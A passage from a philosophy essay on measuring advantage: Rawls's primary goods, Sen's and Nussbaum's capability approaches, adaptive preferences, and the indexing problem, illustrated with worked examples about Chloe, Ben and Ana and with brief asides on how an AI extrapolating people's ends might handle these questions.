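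The change from persons to societies matters because a society could be rich, peaceful and scientifically advanced while one family owned nearly everything and Chloe still could not board a bus. One reader, David Mathers, noticed that the essay did not mention concentration of power or wealth. MacAskill does address power elsewhere. Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with him, recorded in February 2026, lists how widely power is spread, and who holds it, among the key questions about viatopia. MacAskill says there that he strongly favours distributing power, because any single ruler probably has mistaken values and would be less likely to correct them without equals to argue with. In the full transcript from 80,000 Hours, he suggests that an AI's own goal might be a world in which power is widely shared, AIs are not in charge and people are able to reflect.

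The list also gives no way to resolve conflicts between its items. MacAskill criticizes solving urgent problems one at a time because this approach gives no guidance on whether to speed up AI to cure disease sooner or slow down to become wiser and safer first. But his own list includes both abundance and low risk without ranking them. Rawls's trustee had the same difficulty with income and religious liberty, and Rawls needed a separate argument to put liberty first. Mathers also asks why we should be any better at describing a good intermediate society than an ideal one. MacAskill can reply that almost every plan for the future requires people to avoid extinction, so we can be fairly sure about that condition. We have much less reason to be sure about how people should reflect.

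Wei Dai, another reader, objects that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so they will also disagree about which debates have gone well. *why viatopia is important* quotes an earlier description by MacAskill, which says that many moral points of view should be able to flourish in a viatopia. That is hard to combine with arranging debate so that the better ideas win. The organizers either favour the ideas they have decided in advance are better, or let people choose freely and so favour whatever attracts followers. Ana's convent might lose half its members in a free competition even though no one had shown that contemplation is a mistake.

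MacAskill compares viatopia to the convention that wrote the American constitution, which fixed a process for making decisions and left the results open. He also wants these arrangements to be hard to overturn. That protects them from a dictator, but it also makes the designers' mistakes hard to correct, which is why Yudkowsky withdrew his own rules. A process can also favour some ends as much as a result can. One that keeps every future open as long as possible suits people who are still looking for their ends better than people who have found them. Ana may have done her reflecting before she took her vow, and might prefer a society that did not keep inviting her to reconsider.

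## Sen's objection that the same goods do different things for different people

Even in a rich and peaceful society, Chloe may be unable to board a bus because it has steps, though she has the fare and no law forbids her to travel. In "Equality of What?", a 1979 lecture at Stanford, Amartya Sen argued that a measure like Rawls's misses problems like hers because it counts what people have and not what they can do with it. He also argued that measures of satisfaction can miss them.

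### Fetishism

Sen objected to Rawls's list as a whole because it contains only goods, whereas a person's advantage is a relation between the person and the goods. A loaf of bread benefits people by feeding them, and how well it feeds them depends on their size, their health and how hard they work. Someone who ranks people by how many loaves they have treats bread as if it were valuable apart from what it does for anyone. Sen called this "fetishism", a word that recalls Marx's attack on the worship of commodities.

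Rawls always described income as a means, and he explains why primary goods matter by pointing to what people can do with them. Sen's objection is that he then compares people by the goods themselves. He looks at income rather than what income does, and at the social bases of self-respect rather than self-respect. Rawls did this to keep his measure public, so what Sen saw as a mistake was partly a deliberate choice. The objection also fits some primary goods better than others. The philosopher Bernard Williams, reviewing a later book by Sen in the London Review of Books, pointed out that freedom is itself one of Rawls's primary goods, so it is odd to call them all mere means to freedom.

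Sen said that primary goods might be quite a good guide to advantage if people closely resembled one another. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) describes two poor men whose bodies differ. One earns more and eats more than the other, but he ends up more undernourished because he has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. He is richer, but it would be strange to say that he has the higher standard of living.

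Rawls had set disability aside as a hard case that might distract our moral judgment. In the lecture, Sen replied that hard cases exist, and that leaving them out of a theory for fear of making a mistake may lead to the opposite mistake. He proposed that people who care about equality should look at "basic capabilities", such as being able to move about, be well enough nourished and take part in the life of the community. He presented this as extending Rawls's approach by shifting attention from goods to what goods do for people.

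### Chloe's hundred units

Suppose Chloe and Ben each have 100 units of income. Ben spends 5 on getting around. To get around as well as he does, Chloe has to spend 45 on her wheelchair, its repairs and taxis that can carry it. Although their incomes are equal, she has 55 units left for everything else she wants to do, and he has 95.

To leave them with equal amounts for their other ends, someone would have to move t units from Ben to Chloe, so that:

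100 + t − 45 = 100 − t − 5

This gives t = 20. Chloe would have 120 and Ben 80, and each would have 75 left after paying for mobility. This gives them equal freedom only if Chloe's 45 units buy her as much mobility as Ben's 5 buy him, and if the remaining money is equally useful to both. If she can take a taxi to her wholesaler's warehouse but can't get up its steps, she still has less freedom than he does.

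Transferring money may also be the wrong remedy if much of Chloe's mobility cost comes from the way the town is built rather than from her body. Suppose the town installs ramps and buys low-floor buses, which costs Chloe and Ben 5 units each in taxes and cuts her mobility costs from 45 to 15. Out of the 95 each has after tax, Chloe has 80 left for other things and Ben has 90. They are not quite equal, but both have more than the 75 they would have had after the transfer.

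### From goods to a capability set

In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen set out the steps that lead from goods to freedom. A person has a bundle of goods, x. Those goods have characteristics, c(x), such as the calories in bread or the travel covered by a bus pass. The person uses these characteristics in some way, f, to achieve a set of functionings, b, which are things a person actually does or is, such as moving about or being well nourished.

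b = f(c(x))

Most people can choose among several bundles of goods, X, and several ways of using them, F. Their capability set, Q, contains every combination of functionings within their reach:

Q = { f(c(x)) : x in X, f in F }

If Chloe and Ben each have a bus pass, they have the same good with the same characteristics. But Ben can use his to ride to a rehearsal across town and Chloe can't, so her capability set is smaller. Conversion factors are the features of people and their surroundings that cause this difference.

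In these terms, Rawls compares people by X. Someone who measures happiness adds another function, h, and compares people by h(b), which is how happy they are with the life they lead. Sen looks at Q, which also includes the lives a person could lead but does not.

The difference matters when someone goes without by choice. A person who fasts and a person who starves may be equally undernourished, but the first could eat. *Reasoning about Development* (Wells 2013) applies this to Gandhi's 1932 fast against untouchability. Gandhi was free to be well nourished but put a moral aim ahead of his own well-being. Ana's poverty is similar if she could leave her order and earn a living. If nobody outside the convent would employ her, she might live exactly the same way but would have a smaller capability set.

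### How much conversion varies

Sen later listed five reasons why people with the same income can differ in what they are able to do. In *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?* (2002), Thomas Pogge goes through the list on behalf of those he calls resourcists, who compare shares of resources as Rawls does. He argues that they can take account of most of these reasons.

| What varies | Example | Pogge's resourcist answer |
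|---|---|---|
| Sharing within the family | A girl gets less of the household's food than her brother | Count what each person receives |
| Local customs | Someone in a rich town needs better clothes to appear in public without shame | Count income relative to other people's |
| Social conditions | Crime or pollution makes the same income worth less | Count safety and public services in each person's share |
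| Physical surroundings | $910 a month in Alaska may be worth less than $900 in San Diego | Subtract the cost of heating and a warm coat |
| Body and mind | Chloe needs more money than Ben to get around | Only a partial answer |

The table shows that Sen's criticism is strongest against people who look only at income. Rawls's list is much broader, although Pogge admits that resourcists, including Rawls, have paid too little attention to differences in surroundings. The main disagreement is about the last row.

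Households with a disabled member can need much more income to live as well as others. The economist Wiebke Kuklys (2004) estimated this difference for the United Kingdom in *A Monetary Approach to Capability Measurement of the Disabled* by adjusting household incomes for the extra needs that come with disability. If a household with a disabled member needs £150 to live as well as another household does on £100, this kind of adjustment divides its income by 1.5. Kuklys reported a "dramatic increase" in measured poverty among these families.

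Sen's *The Idea of Justice* (2009) gives the figures from her later book. In the population as a whole, 17.9 per cent of people lived in families below the poverty line. Among people in families with a disabled member, the figure was 23.1 per cent before the adjustment and 47.4 per cent after it. Sen calls the first increase the "earning handicap" and the second the "conversion handicap". He puts the whole gap at nearly 20 percentage points and attributes about a quarter of it to lower earnings, but this must be a slip. The gap is 29.5 points, and lower earnings account for 5.2 of them, or less than a fifth, so conversion accounts for a larger share than Sen said.

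The size of the result depends heavily on how researchers estimate the extra needs, but other work finds an effect in the same direction. *Estimating the extra costs of disability* notes that disabled people tend to live less well than others on the same income, because they have to spend some of it on their disability, and finds considerably higher risks of poverty after adjusting for this. *Adjusting Estimates of Poverty for the Cost of Disability* (2025), published by Ireland's national human rights commission (IHREC), describes a "double penalty" of lower income and higher spending, and notes that ordinary measures of living standards often miss the higher spending.

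Kuklys expressed capability as an amount of income, so her figures can include only the disadvantages that money would make up for. In *Disability and Multi-Dimensional Quality of Life*, Anand, Roope and colleagues (2019) compared people with and without impaired mobility across many areas of life. The impairment affected many of the things people were able to do, not only how they got around. A few functionings were higher among those who had it.

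### Rawls's reply

Rawls agreed that basic capabilities matter, but he thought his theory already allowed for them. In *Political Liberalism* he argued that the list of primary goods reflects what fully cooperating citizens need, so capabilities shape the list even though nobody measures them when comparing citizens.

When illness or an accident takes someone below the normal range that Rawls assumes for citizens, he would have a legislature provide for restoring them to full participation, once people know how common such misfortunes are and what they cost to treat. Rawls later added that an index of primary goods describes what people can expect over a complete life. Two citizens who are equally entitled to medical care therefore have equal shares, even if one falls ill and uses much more of it.

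This is a reasonable answer for someone with a broken leg, but it is less clear what it offers Chloe. She already runs a business, pays taxes and votes, so in one sense she is a fully cooperating citizen. No treatment will enable her to walk, so medicine cannot bring her into the normal range, and she needs a different bus instead.

In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen makes two objections to leaving special needs to the legislature. First, people have already designed the basic institutions by then using primary goods alone, so disability has had no influence on the design. Second, legislators are likely to provide for conspicuous needs, such as those of blind people, but overlook the many smaller differences in how well people can use what they have. A tendency to fall ill, for instance, may never count as a special need.

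Rawls could answer the first objection by building access into the basic institutions, since nothing in his two principles forbids it. But he would need a reason to do so, and an index that ranks Chloe and Ben as equal does not give him one. Lowry (2018), in *Sen's Capability Critique*, suggests that the disagreement is clearest in what Rawls says about the value of liberties. Rawls allows that the same liberty can be worth less to people who have fewer means of using it. Chloe's freedom of movement is worth less to her than Ben's is to him, though they have the same income. Lowry says that a theory can help us decide whether an inequality is unfair only if the theory includes a way to identify that inequality.

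In "The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good", Rawls took Sen to be saying that primary goods are not what anyone's view of life treats as ultimately important. He also worried that a state that measured what is ultimately important would have to take sides between such views. Sen answered in "Justice: Means versus Freedoms" (1990) that a capability set describes a person's freedom to choose among different lives, and that we can compare people's freedom without agreeing on which life is best. He also argued that a disabled person may have more primary goods than someone else and still be less free. Pogge, who defends comparing people by their resources, thinks Sen is right that capabilities need not be partisan. Being able to move about is useful to almost everyone, while a list of resources could be very partisan if it included access to performances of Verdi.

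### Pogge's defence of resources

Pogge thinks resourcists can do a good deal for Chloe without measuring how well she converts resources. They can say that her town treats her unequally. It built its streets and buses for people who walk, so it owes her ramps for the same reason it owes everyone a vote. He gives the example of traffic signals that make no sound. A society that uses them disadvantages blind people and might make up for it by providing free guide dogs. If the signals made a sound, justice might no longer require the dogs.

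Pogge also thinks it matters how a need arose. A woman disabled by a car in childhood has borne part of the harm caused by a transport system that benefits everyone, so she has a stronger claim to compensation than someone whose equally serious disability has no social cause. Pogge quotes Sen as accepting a related point, that capabilities cannot be the whole of justice. Someone may be unable to do something because another person is violating her freedom or because she is ill, and a theory of justice should not treat these cases alike.

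In Chloe's case, this defence removes most of the disagreement. She had 40 units less than Ben for her other ends before the ramps, and has 10 less after them. Pogge's argument about equal treatment does not cover the remaining gap if it comes only from her body. Sen would still count that gap as an inequality, and moving another 5 units from Ben to Chloe would close it. Kelleher (2013) also finds a good deal of common ground between the two men.

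Pogge gives several reasons not to compensate for the rest. Chloe can say that it is no fault of hers that she needs more, but Ben can reply that it is no fault of his either and ask why he should have less. Both complaints depend on a prior answer to what people should have equally, so neither can settle that question. Pogge then imagines a man whose metabolism is so fast that he needs half as much food again as each of the five other people on his island. The extra food takes six hours of work to produce. Pogge thinks decent people would each work an extra hour alongside him, but out of humanity rather than because justice required it. He also fears that if justice requires us to raise the lowest level of capability, there will be no limit to what we must spend on the people who are hardest to help.

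Pogge's most distinctive objection is about stigma. He argues that to claim compensation for a natural disadvantage, people must say that they are worse endowed than others overall. Pointing to one disadvantage isn't enough, since someone else might reply that he has a different one, such as a terrible memory. Pogge imagines a government office addressing citizens as "Dear Naturally Disfavored". Many disabled people reject that description of themselves, and he thinks a society does better to regard human differences as mere differences.

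This is a good objection to some ways of helping but not to the measure itself. A payment that depends on an official's judgment of Chloe's body may well humiliate her, whereas a low-floor bus doesn't require her to claim anything. She also doesn't need to prove that she is worse off overall. She can say that everyone should be able to get around town and that she can't, and Ben's bad memory doesn't weaken that claim. In her reply to Pogge, *Justifying the capabilities approach to justice* (2012), Elizabeth Anderson defends capabilities partly by arguing that they deal better with discrimination against disabled people and guide public services better.

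Pogge's position is weakest for people who could not meet their own basic needs even in a perfectly accessible society. He says it would be morally intolerable not to feed and care for them, but he denies that they can claim this as a matter of justice. His position is also awkward for Rawls, because Pogge shows that the parties in the original position would probably want to compensate people for poor health and weak talents. The parties care about succeeding in their plans, whatever these turn out to be, and a sickly person is less likely to succeed with the same resources. Pogge avoids this conclusion only because he rejects the original position.

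### People who have learned to want less

Sen's lecture gives two reasons why measuring people's satisfaction instead of their goods could leave Chloe no better off. Suppose Ben and Chloe have 200 units of income to share. Ben's satisfaction is the square root of his income, and Chloe gets half as much satisfaction as he would from any given income. Then suppose that Chloe is naturally cheerful, which adds 5 to her satisfaction whatever her income.

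| Rule for sharing 200 units | Chloe's share | Chloe's share if she is cheerful |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest total satisfaction | 40 | 40 |
| Equal satisfaction | 160 | 100 |
| Equal income | 100 | 100 |
| Equal income after mobility costs of 45 and 5 | 120 | 120 |

A utilitarian gives most of the money to Ben because he gets more satisfaction from it. Someone who wants to equalize satisfaction helps Chloe generously while she is unhappy and stops once she is cheerful, even though she still can't get onto the bus. Sen imagines a disabled man who is content because he is jolly by nature, because he expects little, or because he is religious and looks forward to a reward after death. If we still think that he should be able to get about, the reason cannot be that he is dissatisfied.

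Desires are an unreliable guide for the same reason. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen writes that people whom society has treated badly often lack the courage to want what others want as a matter of course. They protect themselves from disappointment by wanting only what they can get. Philosophers call a desire that has shrunk or shifted in this way an adaptive preference. Sen distinguishes desiring something from valuing it. A person may still value what they have stopped hoping for, and can say without contradiction that they have learned to be happy without it.

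Sen's cheerful man is probably not typical. Anand and colleagues found that impaired mobility has large negative psychological effects, so a satisfaction survey would detect some of the harm. But Sen needs to show only that a deprived person can still be satisfied, and that those who compare people by satisfaction will then overlook him because he has coped well.

### Ana's vow and Chloe's abandoned hope

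Extrapolated ends avoid the charge of fetishism. An AI that assessed how close Chloe is to the life she would want on reflection would take the steps into account, because they are in her way, and would not need a separate theory of conversion. Pogge thinks Sen's argument leads in this direction, since being able to walk is mostly a means. If it is a mistake to measure means, perhaps we should measure how far people achieve their ends. Sen stops at capabilities because he thinks it often matters that a person chose their life rather than merely being given it.

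Adaptive preferences are a greater difficulty. Suppose that at twenty Chloe wanted to be a buyer for a department store and travel to trade fairs. For years her teachers told her to be realistic, and the hotels she tried all had steps. She stopped wanting the job and now says a small shop is enough. Ana once wanted a house and a car, but stopped wanting them after she entered the convent. Both women are content with less than they once wanted, and neither is necessarily mistaken about any fact. An AI that is supposed to respect Ana's vow and recover Chloe's hope has to tell the two cases apart.

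Sen complained that people's present desires fail to show what they would value on "serious and fearless reflection". That standard sounds rather like extrapolation, but the changes Yudkowsky proposes don't include becoming fearless. Chloe could know more and think faster without getting her courage back. If she wishes she were braver, she might get it back by becoming more the person she wishes to be. But after years of disappointment, she may have come to admire people who accept their lot, and so not wish to be braver.

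The AI could instead work out what each woman would want if her circumstances had been different. Chloe would probably still want to travel if the streets had never had steps, but Ana would probably still want a house if she had grown up in a family of property developers. To treat Chloe's answer as revealing and Ana's as irrelevant, the AI must already regard steps as an obstacle and a religious upbringing as a legitimate influence. Sen's examples don't settle this, since he names religion among the things that can reconcile people to deprivation.

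A more promising test is to compare the options each woman had. Ana could have kept her money, and she can leave the convent tomorrow, whereas Chloe could not have stayed in those hotels. This is the difference between fasting and starving, and the test requires no opinion about whether contemplation is better than trade. But everyone lacks countless options, and most of them don't matter. Williams observes that anyone who introduces a new washing powder creates indefinitely many new choices, so we cannot compare people's freedom by counting options without knowing which ones are important. Even the easy judgment that being able to enter ordinary buildings is more important than choosing between washing powders depends on a view about what matters in a life.

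The AI might get this judgment from the people themselves, by telling each woman how her desires arose and asking whether she still endorses them. Ana may say that her upbringing led her to something good. If Chloe is angry, the AI can conclude that she doesn't endorse hers. But she may instead say that giving up travel taught her what she really cares about. Some people do learn this from a setback, while others say it because the alternative is too painful to think about. Asking other people would help if they had not adapted too, but in a society that has taught nearly all women to expect little, their agreement is weak evidence. Williams thought that Sen needed a theory of "false consciousness" to explain why many women have failed to understand their own capabilities, and an AI extrapolating people's volition would need one too.

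So extrapolation seems unable to separate the two cases without some prior view of what matters, though that view can be fairly modest. Perhaps a person's renunciation deserves less trust if they lacked an income, an education, the freedom to leave or the ability to get about when they made it. That test would usually protect Ana's vow and raise a doubt about Chloe's contentment. But these conditions are a short list of primary goods and basic capabilities, and the AI would need the list before it began to extrapolate. Lowry's *Beyond Equality of What* reaches a similar conclusion about politics, arguing that liberals cannot adequately answer Sen while staying neutral in the usual way about what makes a life good.

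Despite the doubt about her contentment, Chloe may really prefer the shop, and it would be insulting to treat every modest wish of a disabled person as a symptom. The AI could remove the steps, leave her desires alone and see what she does. That works fairly well if she is twenty-five. But if she is sixty when the ramps arrive, she may stay in her shop even if she would never have given up travelling by choice.

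## Listing and weighing capabilities

To decide whether to trust Chloe's contentment, an AI would need to know which freedoms she ought to have had. Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum disagree about whether to list such freedoms in advance. Even people who agree on a list have to compare someone who has more of one item with someone who has more of another. The most natural rules for this comparison contradict one another, whether people are comparing primary goods, capabilities or progress toward the ends they would have on reflection.

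### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

In "Aristotelian Social Democracy" (1990), Nussbaum contrasted Rawls's thin theory with her own "thick vague" conception of the good. It is thick because it describes human ends in every main area of life, such as health, friendship and play, and not only means. It is vague because it leaves people and societies to fill in the details. In her later books, the conception became a list of ten central capabilities:

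1. life, of a normal length;
2. bodily health, including food and shelter;
3. bodily integrity, which covers moving about freely, safety from violence, and choice in sex and reproduction;
4. senses, imagination and thought, developed by education;
5. emotions, such as being able to love and to grieve;
6. practical reason, the ability to form a conception of the good and plan one's life;
7. affiliation, which covers living with others and having the social bases of self-respect;
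8. living with concern for other species;
9. play;
10. control over one's environment, through politics, property and work.

Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, explain that Nussbaum selects capabilities by asking which freedoms are so central that a life without them is unworthy of human dignity. This rules out many things people might be able to do. Being able to become a hitman, for instance, adds nothing to anyone's flourishing. A government's task is to bring every citizen up to a threshold level of each selected capability, though Ratti and Graves say it is unclear where the thresholds lie. Nussbaum largely leaves each country's courts and legislature to set them.

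The list is more specific than Rawls's and much less specific than anyone's thick ends:

| | Primary good | Central capability | Thick end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Freedom of conscience | Practical reason | Silence and prayer in her order |
| Ben | Income | Senses, imagination and thought | Playing string quartets |
| Chloe | Free choice of occupation | Control over one's environment | Running her shop |

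Ben could spend his income on a violin or a motorbike. Nussbaum is more specific, because she names a part of life in which he should have real opportunities, but she does not specify an activity such as playing quartets. Her list also overlaps with Rawls's theory. It includes the social bases of self-respect, and its capability for practical reason is close to Rawls's moral power to form and revise a conception of the good.

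### Why Sen declines to write a list

Sen has often named capabilities he thinks important. In "Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason" (2004), he objects only to a single fixed list that theorists draw up without public discussion. When India became independent in 1947, he says, it was reasonable to concentrate on elementary education and basic health, and not to worry much about whether everyone could communicate across the country. The internet has since made that capability far more important. People also need different lists for different purposes, since a study of famine and a review of disability benefits measure different things. Sen thinks public discussion can improve people's understanding of what matters, and that a list made in advance would cut that discussion short.

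Nussbaum answers that freedom in general is not a good thing, since some freedoms are trivial and others harm people. She thinks Sen cannot say which inequalities are unjust unless he says which capabilities count. Wells reports that she rejects much of Sen's framework as too vague or unworkable. Wells himself thinks philosophers often expect the wrong kind of theory from Sen, who usually tries to show that one way of looking at a problem is better than another for some purpose, not that it is the only correct one.

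If Chloe's town discusses what its residents should be able to do, she can explain how steps affect her day, and her neighbours may learn something no philosopher would have told them. But if she has stopped hoping to travel, she may not bring it up. Nussbaum's list already includes moving about freely, so a town that uses it has to consider Chloe even if she says nothing. Nussbaum also describes her list as open to revision, so Sen's example from India counts more against a permanent list than against hers. I think a short list better protects people who have learned to ask for little, and discussion is a better way to find out what its items require.

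### Capabilities people leave unused

Rawls's worry about taking sides between views of the good applies more to Nussbaum's list than to Sen's few examples, because many people do not put much value on play or concern for other species. Wells notes that some critics, including the economist Robert Sugden, consider even Sen's approach illiberal because it is not neutral about what a flourishing life is.

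Nussbaum's main reply is that governments should secure capabilities and let people decide whether to use them. Ana owns nothing and has given up sex, so she leaves parts of two central capabilities unused. Nobody would make her use them, and she can support other people's right to own property without wanting any herself. Nussbaum borrows from Rawls the hope that people of different religions could accept the list for political purposes, each for their own reasons.

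This is a good reply about adults, but an unused capability can still affect someone's way of life. Nussbaum accepts that the state may require children to go to school, because otherwise they could not develop the capabilities they will need later. And some people want to give up an option for good. A law that always lets Ana reclaim her property prevents her from making a vow she can never take back. A defender of the list can say that being able to make such a vow matters less than being able to leave, but that means siding against people who want the vow. Rawls is in much the same position, since he protects Ana's freedom to leave by appealing to an ideal of citizens who can revise their ends.

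### More of one good and less of another

Even if everyone accepts a list, Rawls's parties must still weigh the goods on it, as Wolff (2013) explains in *The Indexing Problem Part One*. If one principle of justice would provide at least as much of every primary good as another, and more of at least one, the parties will prefer it. But if it would provide more income and less power, they need an index, a rule for putting bundles of different goods in a single ranking. Rawls admitted that here we must "rely on our intuitive capacities".

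In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973), the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that constructing an index of more than one primary good is in principle as hard as comparing people's satisfaction, the problem Rawls had started with. He gives the example of a haemophiliac who needs treatment costing about $4,000 a year to be roughly as safe from bleeding as other people. If Rawls added health to his list to account for this, he would have to say how much money a given amount of health is worth, and people disagree about that. A longer list makes the weighing harder, since Rawls's five headings give 10 pairs of goods to compare and Nussbaum's ten capabilities give 45.

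Sen responds by starting with the easy cases. If one life contains more of some valuable thing than another and no less of any, it has the higher standard of living. In his Tanner Lectures on the subject, he calls this the "dominance partial ordering". It is partial because it does not rank two lives if each has more of something valuable than the other. Although this ordering seems cautious, it conflicts with another cautious idea, that Ben's own priorities should count when we ask which of two situations is better for Ben.

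To see the conflict, let x be free time, in units of five hours a week, and y be income, in units of £5,000 a year. Ben wants time to practise and values a bundle at 3x + y. Chloe wants to expand her shop and values the same bundle at x + 3y. This example ignores her mobility costs.

| Bundle | Free time (x) | Income (y) | Value to Ben | Value to Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 2 | 32 | 16 |
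| a′ | 11 | 3 | 36 | 20 |
| b | 2 | 10 | 16 | 32 |
| b′ | 3 | 11 | 20 | 36 |

The values only show how each person ranks the bundles. Nothing here assumes that a point for Ben equals a point for Chloe. Now compare four situations:

- Ben is better off with a than with b′, because he prefers it (32 to 20).
- Ben with b′ is better off than Chloe with b, because he has more of both goods.
- Chloe is better off with b than with a′, because she prefers it (32 to 20).
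- Chloe with a′ is better off than Ben with a, because she has more of both goods.

By following the chain round, we reach the conclusion that Ben with a is better off than Ben with a, which is impossible.

This would make it impossible to apply Rawls's rule about the worst off. Suppose that in one society Ben has a and Chloe has a′, while in another Ben has b′ and Chloe has b. Ben is worst off in the first society and Chloe in the second, since each has less of both goods than the other. To choose between the societies, we have to ask whether Ben is better off with a than Chloe is with b. The first two steps of the chain imply that he is, so we should choose the first society. But the last two imply that Chloe is better off, so we should choose the second.

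The two goods could also be capabilities, such as play and control over one's environment, and the values could be those that Ben and Chloe would have after any amount of reflection, provided that they still disagreed. The same contradiction can arise with one person, if Ben might on reflection come to care most about touring or most about home. An AI would contradict itself about him if it respected each possible Ben's ranking and also assumed that any Ben with more of everything was better off.

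### What the theorems assume

I chose the numbers to produce a cycle, but economists and philosophers have proved that the conflict is general. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2013), in *Liberal Resourcism*, give two short proofs. One makes three assumptions:

- Anyone who has at least as much of every good as another person is at least as well off.
- There could be two people who rank some pair of bundles in opposite orders, and each is better off with the bundle they prefer.
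- A chain of people who are each at least as well off as the next cannot lead back to its start if anyone in it is strictly better off than the next.

The first assumption implies that two people with the same bundle are equally well off, so Ben and Chloe are equally well off when both have a and when both have b. But Ben is better off with a than with b, and Chloe is better off with b than with a. These claims cannot all be true.

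Sen would reject the idea that the same goods make everyone equally well off, because people convert goods into functionings at different rates. So in the other proof, Tungodden and Vallentyne compare two people only when one has more of every good, and assume that this person is at least as well off as the other. They also assume continuity, which means that if someone is better off with one bundle than with another, this remains true after a small enough loss from the better bundle and a small enough gain to the worse one. Continuity guarantees that bundles like a′ and b′ exist. Ben would still prefer a if we added a unit of each good to b, and if his preference were weaker, we could add a tenth of a unit instead.

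In *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings*, the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu (2007) had already shown that dominance conflicts with even a minimal respect for differences in people's values. As Tungodden and Vallentyne state the result, dominance means that a person with more of some functionings than another, and no less of any, is at least as well off. The result also assumes continuity and transitivity. Transitivity means that if one situation is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third.

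Pattanaik and Xu (2008), in *On Dominance and Context-dependence in Multi-attribute Decisions*, proved a version that replaces transitivity with the weaker requirement that strict judgments never form a cycle, but their version requires dominance to make a person strictly better off, as it does in the example of Ben and Chloe. They also point out that the problem arises outside justice. Someone may prefer any car that is both more comfortable and more stylish, but care more about comfort when comparing two Mercedes and more about style when comparing two Bentleys. This person's preferences can't be both transitive and continuous.

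Comparing people's freedom instead of what they achieve doesn't help. Pattanaik and Xu (2024), in *Multidimensional Well-Being, Deprivation and Inequality*, prove a similar result for the sets of functionings people can choose from. The result holds because people with different values also disagree about which sets give them more freedom.

### Ranking fewer cases

Sen accepts an incomplete ranking of options. Wells explains that Sen distinguishes choosing the best option from choosing one that is not worse than any other, and only the former requires a complete ranking. Followers of Rawls can take a similar approach. In *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle*, Gibbard (1979) objects that Rawls gives no adequate directions for constructing an index, and proposes a version of the difference principle that uses a partial ordering of people's prospects instead.

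But an incomplete ranking can still contain the cycle. Sen's intersection approach ranks people only where every reasonable way of weighting the goods gives the same answer. Ben's 3 and 11 beat Chloe's 2 and 10 under any positive weights, so the approach includes dominance across people and leads to the same contradiction once we respect people's own rankings. Brun and Tungodden (2004) show in *Non-welfaristic theories of justice* that the approach does not solve the problem.

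We would therefore be unable to say who is better off even in some cases where one person has more of everything. Tungodden and Vallentyne would compare Ben only with people who rank bundles as he does, or whose ranking has the same structure with the goods swapped. By the formulas above, Chloe's ranking is a mirror image of Ben's, so he is as well off with 10 and 2 as she is with 2 and 10. But Tungodden and Vallentyne add that free time and income could never be swapped in this way, because income has no upper limit but the hours in a week do. They concede that their method may leave too many comparisons undecided to guide policy.

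Pattanaik and Xu consider a less drastic change, which keeps dominance only for comparisons between very well-off and very badly-off people. For example, someone with 20 units of each good would count as better off than someone with 1 of each. Neither Ben nor Chloe would prefer the smaller bundle, so no cycle arises. A capability theorist whose main concern is severe deprivation can accept this. A Rawlsian will find it harder to accept, because when institutions are already fairly just, she needs to know which of two modest positions is worse. An AI that acted only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed could also leave many comparisons unmade, but it would have no guidance when helping Ben meant taking something from Chloe.

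### One standard for everyone

We can also avoid the cycle by ranking everyone's bundles in the same way, whatever each person prefers. Suppose officials add the two goods together. Then a and b each score 12, and a′ and b′ each score 14, for both Ben and Chloe. Tungodden and Vallentyne mention a widely used measure of this kind, the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines a country's income, education and health.

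The disadvantage is that officials may count a change as a loss even though everyone wants it. If Ben has b′ and Chloe has a′, each scores 14. If Ben moves to a and Chloe to b, each scores only 12, although both prefer the change. Counting this as a loss violates what economists call the Pareto principle, the rule that a change everybody prefers is an improvement. Brun and Tungodden call the conflict between this principle and an index of primary goods the "indexing impasse".

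A Rawlsian has a fairly good answer. Suppose Ben has b′ and can work less, giving up one unit of income for each unit of free time he gains. If he gives up nine units of income, he ends up with 12 units of free time and 2 of income, which he values at 38, more than the 32 he gets from a. Chloe can do the reverse. The higher score then measures something both of them can use, and what they do with it is their own responsibility. But this only works for goods that people can exchange. People can't sell a vote to buy self-respect, and Chloe can't trade her free time for a step-free bus if none exists.

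Nussbaum can accept thresholds as a common standard. Suppose everyone should have at least 3 units of each good. Then Ben with a and Chloe with b both fall short, while a′ and b′ are both sufficient. She needs no index for this, because she does not let a surplus of one capability make up for a shortage of another. Tungodden and Vallentyne quote her as saying there must be a "prior evaluation" of which capabilities are central to human dignity. But if the town can help only one person, the thresholds do not settle whether Ben's missing unit of income matters more than Chloe's missing unit of free time. Ben also prefers a to b′, even though a leaves him below the threshold and b′ would not.

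A defender of extrapolated ends can accept this solution only if people would choose the common standard themselves on reflection. Otherwise, the AI would be overruling their considered view of their own lives.

### Putting one good first

A strict order, like the one in which Rawls puts the basic liberties first, violates the continuity assumption. If health always came before money, the smallest gain in health would outweigh any loss of money. Tungodden and Vallentyne find this implausible as an account of how well off someone is. In 1988 the economist Douglas Blair similarly found that Rawls's argument as a whole was compatible only with very simple and unattractive indexes, in which some primary goods matter enormously more than others.

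The order must also be the same for everyone. If Ben always put free time first and Chloe always put income first, he would still prefer a to b′ and she would still prefer b to a′, so the cycle would remain. Arrow notes that Rawls's case for putting liberty first assumes that everyone would rank it first once they reached a certain level of wealth. He treats this as an empirical claim and adds that if it were true, a utilitarian would also put liberty first.

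Even if the basic liberties take priority over other goods, we still have to identify the worst off by those other goods, since the basic liberties are equal in a just society. Ben and Chloe can agree completely about liberty and still disagree about time and money. A Rawlsian can therefore use a fixed order to put the liberties first but needs another way to weigh the remaining goods. Nussbaum would not rank her ten capabilities this way. A defender of extrapolated ends could accept whatever order people would agree on after reflection, if there is one.

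### When the person with less is better off

Tungodden and Vallentyne prefer to give up dominance across people. They imagine someone who has 100 oranges and one apple but cares almost only about apples, and someone else who has 99 oranges and no apples but cares almost only about oranges. The apple lover has more of both fruits, yet it is hard to believe that she is better off. Similarly, we could deny that Ben with b′ is better off than Chloe with b, because although he has slightly more of everything, he has hardly any of what he most wants.

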